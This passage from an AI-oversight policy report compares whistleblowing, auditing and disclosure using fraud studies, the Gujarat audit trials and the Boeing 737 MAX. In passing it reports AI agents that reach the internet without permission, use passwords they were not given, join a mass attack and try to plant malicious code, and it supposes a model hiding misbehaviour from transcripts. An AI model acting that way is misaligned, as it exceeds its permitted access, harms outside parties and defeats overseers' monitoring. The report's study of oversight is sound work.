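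None of the proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then expires, so the FRONTIER Act, Moran's draft and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would all have to start again. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

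## Corporate fraud and factory pollution: measured effects of tips, audits and disclosure

Legislators choosing between these bills have very little data on the effects of the three checks. No controlled study has compared AI developers that face them with developers that don't, and one would be hard to run because there are so few frontier developers. Researchers have measured the effects of similar checks in other fields, mainly accounting fraud in the United States and factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

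### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that no single group dominated in exposing them. In an earlier draft (2007), they credited employees with 19 per cent of the cases, industry regulators with 16, the media and auditors with 14 each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, with 6. People whose job was to find fraud found 35 per cent of it before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards.

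Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by who has access to information and partly by who gains money or reputation from speaking up. In the draft, they also found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

The newest large survey, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers much smaller crimes. It draws on 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. A typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone caught it. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the cases, according to the association's announcement, reprinted in Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* adds that 55 per cent of the tips came from employees, and that tips uncovered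 almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24 per cent of all cases (0.43 × 0.55), fairly close to the 19 per cent in the study of large companies.

These figures are good evidence that employees find fraud that professional inspectors miss, but they do not measure how much worse detection would be without employees' tips. Both studies credit whoever exposed the fraud first. If an engineer reports a fraud in March that an auditor would have found in April, the studies credit the engineer with the whole case, although the tip exposed it only a month sooner.

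Both studies also leave out frauds that nobody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how many there are by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to find new auditors and came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. They concluded that in normal times employees, auditors, regulators and journalists together detect only about a third of large companies' frauds, even though the field has standard accounts, licensed auditors and decades of case law.

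### Paying people to report

Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it recovers through their tips, under a programme created by the Dodd-Frank Act. Fear that a colleague might claim such a reward should deter some managers from committing fraud. This deterrent effect is hard to test because, as Berger and Lee point out, the programme applied to all listed American companies at almost the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

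In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that were already exposed to state whistleblower laws with companies that were not. Some states had False Claims Acts, under which a whistleblower could earn a reward for exposing accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund had invested. Companies exposed to these laws between 2008 and 2010 already had a reason to fear whistleblowers, so the new federal reward should have changed their behaviour less than it changed the behaviour of other companies.

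Berger and Lee measured the risk of fraud with the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely they are to contain a serious misstatement. Companies that had not faced a state law lowered their scores by more than the others, by up to 22 per cent, according to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work?*.

Lee's 2017 dissertation used differences in when states adopted whistleblower laws between 1987 and 2010, and found that exposure to such a law reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 per cent. Wiedman and Zhu (2018), in *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, examined accruals, the entries that record income and costs before any cash moves, and concluded that the Dodd-Frank programme also deterred aggressive reporting.

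The main weakness is that an F-score measures how suspicious a company's accounts look, rather than whether it committed fraud. A finance department that learned to make its accounts look more ordinary would lower its score without becoming more honest. Still, comparing the two groups of companies removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as the recovery from the financial crisis, and a fall of this kind is about the best evidence of deterrence that researchers can get.

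This evidence is about rewards, however. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would compensate employees for retaliation but pay them nothing for a useful tip, so these studies give no reason to expect it to deter as strongly. Rewards for AI tips would also need a source of money. The SEC pays its whistleblowers out of penalties, but there would be no penalty to draw on if a danger broke no law.

### Reports that stay inside the company

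Companies often worry that rewards will tempt staff to bypass their managers. In several of the SEC's annual reports, roughly four in five of the insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns within the company. This is reassuring, but the figure covers only people whose tips led to successful cases. It also mostly counts internal reports that failed, because employees usually have no reason to go to the SEC when a manager fixes the problem.

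*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, provided by a firm that runs reporting systems for other companies. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

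In an article on their research, Stubben and Welch (2018) argue that a high number of reports reflects managers who try to deal with trouble early, and does not necessarily mean that a company has more trouble. They compare the companies to families in which teenagers do or don't bring their problems to the dinner table.

That interpretation is plausible, but the study cannot show that the reports themselves prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage its staff to speak up and avoid breaking the law. All the companies had bought a reporting system from the same firm, so they may care more about complaints than most companies do.

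The result should still make officials careful with the figures on employee reports that California will publish. A developer whose staff file forty internal reports a year may well be safer than one whose staff file none. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, but Stubben and Welch did not show that merely having a channel matters, since every company in their data had one.

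### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, where plants with high potential to pollute must submit an annual emissions audit. The auditor visits three times, samples air and water, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board. Before the trial, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Auditors, plants and the regulator all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, despite several formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. J-PAL's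 *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* infers that many auditors did not carry out all the tests.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution board to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, while the rest kept the old system. The new rules ran in 2009 and 2010.

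| Step | Old system | New system | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random | A plant could no longer shop for a lenient auditor |
| Paying the auditor | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees | The fee covered real tests and did not depend on the result |
| Checking the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced | An auditor who invented a reading might get caught |
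| Rewarding accuracy (second year only) | None | From 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half | Honest work paid better than careless work |

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants still under the old system, to check how honest it was. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent in the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

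Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly about the plants that the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it accurately.

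A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group had a large influence on the average, and the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

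The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, because honest reports put them at much greater risk of severe penalties. The regulator ordered closure or cut off utilities, or threatened to, in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

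The trial tested the four steps as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the steps depend on one another. Auditors could pocket higher pay without reporting more accurately, re-checks would do little if auditors still won customers by being lenient, and random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the work. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus itself helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately.

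The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment and re-checks in January 2015, according to *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, the project's page at 3ie, which funds such evaluations.

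Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, and it does not limit how long an auditor can keep the same client. The share of false audits in Illinois may differ from Gujarat's 29 per cent. But Gujarat's results weaken the usual defence of such arrangements, that qualified professionals protect their reputations, because its auditors were qualified too.

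### Twice as many inspections, little less pollution

In a second trial, run at the same time but published later, the same researchers tested whether the regulator's own inspectors would have more effect if they simply visited more often (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The article's supplement shows that they randomly split 960 plants into two equal groups. Plants in one group got at least one extra inspection early in the year, then had a two-in-three chance of another in each of the following three quarters, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*.

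In their working paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) report that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules. But compliance rose only slightly, and average emissions did not fall significantly. Inspectors found no more of the extreme polluters, and the regulator did not impose its costly penalties more often. The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the limits, which had no significant effect either.

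The explanation is that the regulator already had a fair idea of which plants polluted most. When it chose where to inspect, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The extra inspections went to plants at random, so they mostly found modest violations that the regulator rarely punished. Using a mathematical model of the regulator's and the plants' decisions, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also think that the regulator's information was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

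For AI, this suggests that doing more evaluations helps much less than targeting them well. Evaluators could use employee tips or incident reports to choose their targets. However, the Gujarat regulator chose its targets from its own experience, so the trial does not measure how much tips help.

Publishing an inspection's results can also improve compliance at other workplaces. In a 2020 study, the economist Matthew Johnson examined the US workplace safety agency, which had begun issuing press releases about employers with large fines. He compared the areas around employers whose fines were just above or just below the threshold for a press release. One release improved compliance at similar workplaces nearby as much as 210 extra inspections would have. This is a large effect, but it concerns violations that a government inspector had already confirmed. A developer's description of its own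 safeguards is a different kind of disclosure, and Gujarat's old audit reports are a better guide to what can go wrong with it.

### Do tips make auditors more effective?

None of these results shows whether the checks are complements or substitutes. An ideal study would need four groups of companies, with neither check, with employee reporting only, with independent evaluation only, and with both. It would then calculate:

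interaction = (both − reporting only) − (evaluation only − neither)

Each term is the share of problems caught. A positive result would mean the checks are complements, and a negative result would mean they are substitutes.

The closest evidence comes from a study of what auditors do after a whistleblower goes to the government. In *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, Kuang, Lee and Qin examined 23,923 company-years (one company in one year) from 2004 to 2014. In 770 of these, an employee's allegation to a federal agency or in a federal lawsuit became known. Among the companies without allegations, the researchers gave extra weight to those that resembled the accused companies in size, profits and other respects, to make the comparison fairer.

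| | Allegation upheld or settled | Allegation dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Company-years | 237 | 533 |
| Increase in a typical audit fee | About $363,000 | About $156,000 |
| Auditor's chance of finding a serious weakness in financial controls | 18.7%, up from 5.9% | No significant change |

Auditors charged about 9 per cent more on average when a company faced an allegation, which suggests that they did more work. They criticised the company's controls more often only when the allegation later proved to have substance. More than two thirds of the allegations were dismissed, so it is encouraging that auditors did not treat them all alike. Among companies that faced allegations, those whose auditors made more effort were less likely to have to correct that year's accounts later.

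Tips probably help auditors find problems, but the jump from 5.9 to 18.7 per cent does not measure how much. Companies with a well-founded allegation are more likely to have weak controls, so their auditors would have found more weaknesses even without a tip. Higher fees may also partly reflect the risk of a lawsuit. Because every company in the sample had an auditor, the study has no group with employee reporting only and none with neither check, so it cannot be used to calculate the interaction between the two.

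Audit fees were already higher in the year before an allegation became public, when many of the complaints were probably circulating inside the company, but auditors did not criticise the company's controls any more often in that year. Kuang and colleagues interviewed seven auditors, who said they read the log of internal complaints but seldom investigate complaints the company is already handling. The company may also filter what it shows them. One partner said that auditors may take internal complaints as a sign that the reporting channel works well, and that a lack of complaints is more likely to attract attention.

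This fits what Stubben and Welch found, but it also means an auditor may rely on a logged complaint instead of doing some of their own work. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake after learning that a developer's safety team had looked into an alert, as OpenAI's responders had on 27 June.

*Whistleblowing allegations and auditor resignation* (2025) found that auditors of companies accused by whistleblowers were significantly less likely to resign than auditors of similar companies. They may stay out of diligence, but the recent rise in these clients' audit fees also gives them a financial reason to stay.

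Whistleblowers may help prosecutors as well. Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) studied government enforcement against companies that had misstated their finances. According to Kuang and colleagues' summary of the study, cases with a whistleblower ended in higher penalties and took longer. Inside evidence could well explain the higher penalties, since it helps to prove who knew what. But employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway.

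The evidence so far suggests that external tips and audits are complements, though no one has tested this properly. Internal complaints and audits may sometimes be substitutes. The clearest substitutes are two versions of the same check. Berger and Lee's method, for example, works because a federal reward adds less where a state reward already exists. The same may be true of overlapping state and federal whistleblower laws on AI.

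Two overlapping trials in Gujarat came close to a proper test of a different pair of safeguards, better audits and extra inspections. Between 116 and 120 plants fell into each of four groups: the new audits, the extra inspections, both and neither. Most research on oversight lacks such a design. But to keep its results easy to interpret, the 2013 study measured emissions only at plants without extra inspections, so its estimate describes the effect of better audits alone. Pollution did fall among the plants most at risk of closure, which suggests that honest audits and real penalties work better together.

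### How far the results carry over

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or even to environmental rules in other countries. AI differs from a textile plant in many ways, some of them very important.

Fraud and pollution are common enough to count, but severe loss of control is not. Suppose that serious incidents happen 10 times a year on average and that a new law prevents 22 per cent of them, borrowing the largest effect from Berger and Lee's work. The average falls to 7.8. If incidents are independent of one another, chance alone will move the yearly count up or down by about 3, which is more than the law does. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously, a researcher would need *n* years of data from before the law and as many from after it:

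2.2 = 2 × √((10 + 7.8) ÷ *n*), so *n* ≈ 15

Fifteen years is too long to wait for an answer about models that change every few months. The actual wait would be even longer because incidents come in clusters, as when about 700 agents joined one attack.

A second obstacle is that the law has no test for loss of control as clear as its tests for pollution and fraud. A regulator can check whether a plant exceeds the limit for particulates, and a court can decide whether accounts are false, but an auditor cannot accurately measure loss of control until it has been defined. Deterrence is also likely to be weaker than it is against fraud, because people usually commit fraud knowingly.

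The checks in the fraud survey typically took a year to expose a fraud. Companies can survive that delay, although more than half recovered none of the money. The attack on Hugging Face was over within three days. If a model did something irreversible, a whistleblower programme that exposed it a year later would only help to assign blame. For the worst cases, checks have to catch the conditions that come before the harm, such as unmonitored tests or ignored alerts. None of these studies measured how well checks do that.

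In some ways, AI misbehavior is easier to expose than corporate fraud. Most of a developer's staff have no wish to protect a misbehaving model, whereas an embezzler hides the evidence from colleagues. AI agents also leave transcripts that often record their reasoning, which dishonest accountants do not. These advantages last only as long as developers keep the transcripts and people can read them.

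The evidence on auditors carries over best, because AI auditors will be people and firms with the same reasons to please a client. Re-checks are the easiest step to copy. METR's researchers did something similar at OpenAI when they traced 100 random messages and discovered how much data was missing. A state could have a second team repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests, without telling the auditor in advance which ones. This works only if the developer keeps the model available.

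Assigning auditors at random is harder for frontier AI developers than it was for factories in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and measuring smoke from a boiler takes a day. Very few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and each needs weeks to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of effort. They also note that auditors have a stronger reason to protect their reputations when there are only a few of them, but add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without oversight. A state agency could therefore assign each developer an auditor for perhaps three years and pay the bill from a levy on the industry. The agency would lose some flexibility, but the developer could no longer reward its auditor for leniency.

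In Gujarat, honest audit reports changed the behaviour of plants that could lose their electricity. No state AI law includes a comparable penalty for frontier developers. If the Gujarat results apply to AI, accurate audits without stronger penalties would better inform the public but do little to change developers' behaviour, unless customers or investors reacted.

Researchers could measure directly how outside evaluation and protected reporting interact, without waiting for a disaster. Each developer runs a very large number of tests, and small deviations, such as an agent using a password it was not given, are common enough to count. A developer could randomly divide its test projects into four groups. Outside evaluators would review projects in the first group, staff in the second would get a protected line to an independent reviewer, the third would have both and the fourth neither. One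 team would then search all the transcripts in the same way to count the deviations each group had missed. With a few hundred projects, the trial could produce a result within a year. Staff would talk across groups, which would blur the comparison, and every project would still need the company's normal monitoring. The trial would also provide little evidence about a model skilled enough to keep its misbehaviour out of the transcripts.

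## The Boeing 737 MAX: how three checks failed together

A failed aircraft design is a closer comparison for loss of control of AI than accounting fraud is, because fraud is deliberate and hardly anyone sets out to build an unsafe aircraft. Aviation also has strict certification, which AI lacks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of a new American airliner before it can carry passengers. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two years later, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

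### The software and the two crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly.

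This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

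The official accident reports agree that MCAS was central but differ on what else mattered. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) says Indonesia's investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, focused on MCAS and the false sensor reading. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, thought a bird had probably broken the sensor. It also argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Even if the NTSB is right about the crew, a design that can leave pilots struggling to control the plane because one sensor broke is dangerous, and the checks on Boeing should have caught it.

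### Boeing's engineers as the FAA's inspectors

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorised representatives", who judged its designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and supervised them. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

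There are good reasons to delegate. The manufacturer knows its aircraft best, the FAA had used the practice for more than 50 years, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Representatives used to deal directly with a contact at the FAA, but from 2005 the company appointed them and they communicated with the agency through its managers. This spared the FAA many routine enquiries, but it also ended the conversations in which an engineer might have mentioned a worry.

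The committee's investigators reconstructed what people at Boeing knew about MCAS and where the information went.

| Date | What people at Boeing knew | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | At least four representatives learned of it; investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA |
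| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system | A representative agreed to the plan |
| 2015 | A representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS | Hours later the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | Colleagues discounted them; the FAA did not hear of them |
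| August 2017 | An alert that should warn pilots when the two sensors disagree did not work on most of the fleet | Boeing planned to repair it in 2020, and told airlines and the FAA only after the first crash |

Boeing was not required to share the test pilot's result, although FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The broken alert was different because the approved design called for a working one on every aircraft. Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft before the first crash despite knowing of the fault.

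Employees outside the certification system also spoke up. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that when he said the military would halt production over such problems, the manager replied that the military does not need to make a profit. Boeing then increased production. Pierson's warning concerned the quality of factory work, so acting on it might not have prevented either crash, but Boeing's response is a fair example of how the company treated bad news.

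### One engineer, three checks

The representative who raised concerns in June 2016 was a Boeing engineer, an evaluator acting for the FAA, and the person best placed to tell the regulator. Boeing's test pilots in particular thought the concerns were overblown, and the company concluded that there was "no real requirement violation". Because one person held all three roles, employee reporting, independent evaluation and disclosure failed together once colleagues had explained the problem away.

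Commercial pressure also affected all three checks. In a 2011 contract, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. According to minutes of the 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's wish to avoid extra pilot training also counted against an engineer's proposal for an additional airspeed indicator. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had faced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

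This is a clear case of common-cause failure. In the earlier invented example, the three checks together would miss 21 problems in 100 if they were independent, but about 35 if 30 of the problems were hidden from all three. If commercial pressure hid 40, they would miss about 42, only slightly fewer than the 50 that disclosure alone would miss.

Protecting whistleblowers would have done little about two problems that secrecy does not explain. The MAX's chief project engineer told investigators that when he approved the stronger MCAS, he did not know that it used only one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA's offices also failed to pass information to one another.

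Information alone was also not enough. On 10 November 2018, twelve days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines. In December the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA wrongly judged that it had time and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. Flight 302 crashed three months later.

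Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". The report's tone is harsh, but an international panel of regulators commissioned by the FAA reached similar conclusions about delegation. The panel found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review and later handed them to Boeing's representatives.

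### What the 2020 law repaired

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. *Division V*, from Senator Cantwell's office, summarises the Act section by section. Several of the Act's provisions closely match the failures.

| Gap | What the law changed |
|---|---|
| Boeing could lawfully keep important findings to itself | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the controls without a pilot's command, or pay up to $1 million |
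| The FAA delegated work on critical systems too readily | The FAA must first verify the assumptions about how people will respond |
| Representatives depended on the company | The FAA approves and removes them, and gives them advisers at the agency; managers who harass or threaten them face fines |
| Aviation whistleblower law did not cover manufacturers' staff in general | It now covers employees, contractors and suppliers |
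| A contract rewarded Boeing for avoiding training | Manufacturers may not offer rebates linked to pilot training |

The ban on rebates is the most unusual of these because it removes a cause of the pressure instead of adding another safeguard against it. A comparable step in AI would be to ban developers from paying bonuses for meeting a release date.

The law protects staff who provide information about actual or alleged violations of aviation safety laws, regulations and standards, as Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Cantwell's office overstates this when it says the law lets staff voice safety concerns without fear of retribution. An engineer whose company had found "no real requirement violation" still could not be sure of protection. The disclosure duty helps because hiding a dangerous system from the FAA is now a violation that staff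 can report. A later law let the FAA fine companies for retaliation, but aviation whistleblowers still have no reward programme, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 at 14,830 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) explains that workers in Renton had opened the panel the previous September to repair rivets, and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody made the required record of the work, so it was never inspected. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators still did not know who had closed the panel seventeen months after the accident. The missing record prevented the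 inspection and hindered the investigation, as a missing log could in AI.

Most of the 2020 reforms deal with the approval of designs, so this accident, which involved a production fault, does not directly test them. But it reflects badly on two parts of the reform effort. The law required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, formal procedures for finding and reducing risks that must include confidential reporting by employees. The FAA did not finish that rule until April 2024. In the meantime, Boeing had a voluntary system, which the NTSB found was inadequate and lacked formal FAA oversight. The NTSB also found that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing fix repeated faults in its records of removed parts.

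Whistleblowers kept coming forward after the law passed, according to National Law Review's *How Many Whistleblowers Does It Take to Make Flying Safe*. One of them, Boeing engineer Sam Salehpour, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that managers had threatened him for raising concerns about the 787. Boeing disputed his claims about the aircraft and said it forbids retaliation. The expert panel that the law set up to examine Boeing provides better evidence of how safe it is for staff to speak up. In February 2024, the panel reported that changes to how the representatives were managed had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that the company could still punish them through their pay or by choosing whom to lay off first. Although the FAA can now decide who represents it, Boeing still pays those representatives.

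### A reporting system that pilots trust

Aviation has a much better record of learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction for approaching Washington. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

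The Aviation Safety Reporting System was set up in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent it more than two million reports of errors and hazards. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because people would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the agency that can take away their licence. NASA's analysts read the reports, call the sender if they need to know more, and remove names and other identifying details. They then alert those who can fix a hazard and put many of the reports in a public database.

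People who report also get limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the breach in another way. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA gives up some punishments for honest mistakes, and in return it hears about many that it would never have discovered.

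The system did not prevent the MAX crashes, and probably could not have. Pilots could not report a fault in software that their manual left out. After the Lion Air crash revealed MCAS, one MAX captain reported to the system that the manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Some engineers did know about MCAS, but the reporting system was not built for them. No reporting system could have handled the near miss that came the day before the Lion Air crash in time. MCAS pushed down the nose of the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew never learned about them.

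### What AI could borrow

Separation from the regulator would be the easiest feature to copy. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does technical work and does not punish companies, could take NASA's role. It would need staff who could understand agents' transcripts and call an engineer back with questions. Developers could also receive limited immunity. The regulator would waive the fine for an accidental breach if the developer reported it quickly and it harmed nobody outside the company.

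Immunity for individuals is harder to transfer to AI. Pilots mainly fear losing their licence, which the FAA can promise not to take. AI engineers have no licence and fear retaliation from their employer, so a regulator's promise does little to protect them unless they also have enforceable protection against dismissal.

Confidentiality would also be weaker. A pilot who reports a mistake at a busy airport is one of many who fly there, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual incident could identify the company and even the team. The body receiving the reports could withhold details or combine several cases before publishing, but both would make the warnings slower and vaguer.

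The lack of settled standards for AI behavior is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a reporting system for AI could accept any hazard that someone thinks worth reporting, as the aviation system does. Engineers may disagree about whether an agent misbehaved or found a clever shortcut, whereas pilots know which altitude they were meant to fly at. Standards matter more for deciding which reports are alike and for granting immunity, which requires a rule that someone has broken.

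Aviation's biggest advantage over AI in learning from incident reports is that flights are repetitive. American airlines make more than ten million flights a year, often in the same types of aircraft between the same airports, so if one crew reports a hazard today, another crew is likely to face it next week. AI models change every few months, so a lesson about one may not apply to its successor. In both fields, reports could not be used to measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

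Hacking tests would be a good place to start, because several organisations run similar ones. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. An anonymous alert then might have led AISI to reconsider the internet access it gave its own agents, two months before one of them tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's project.
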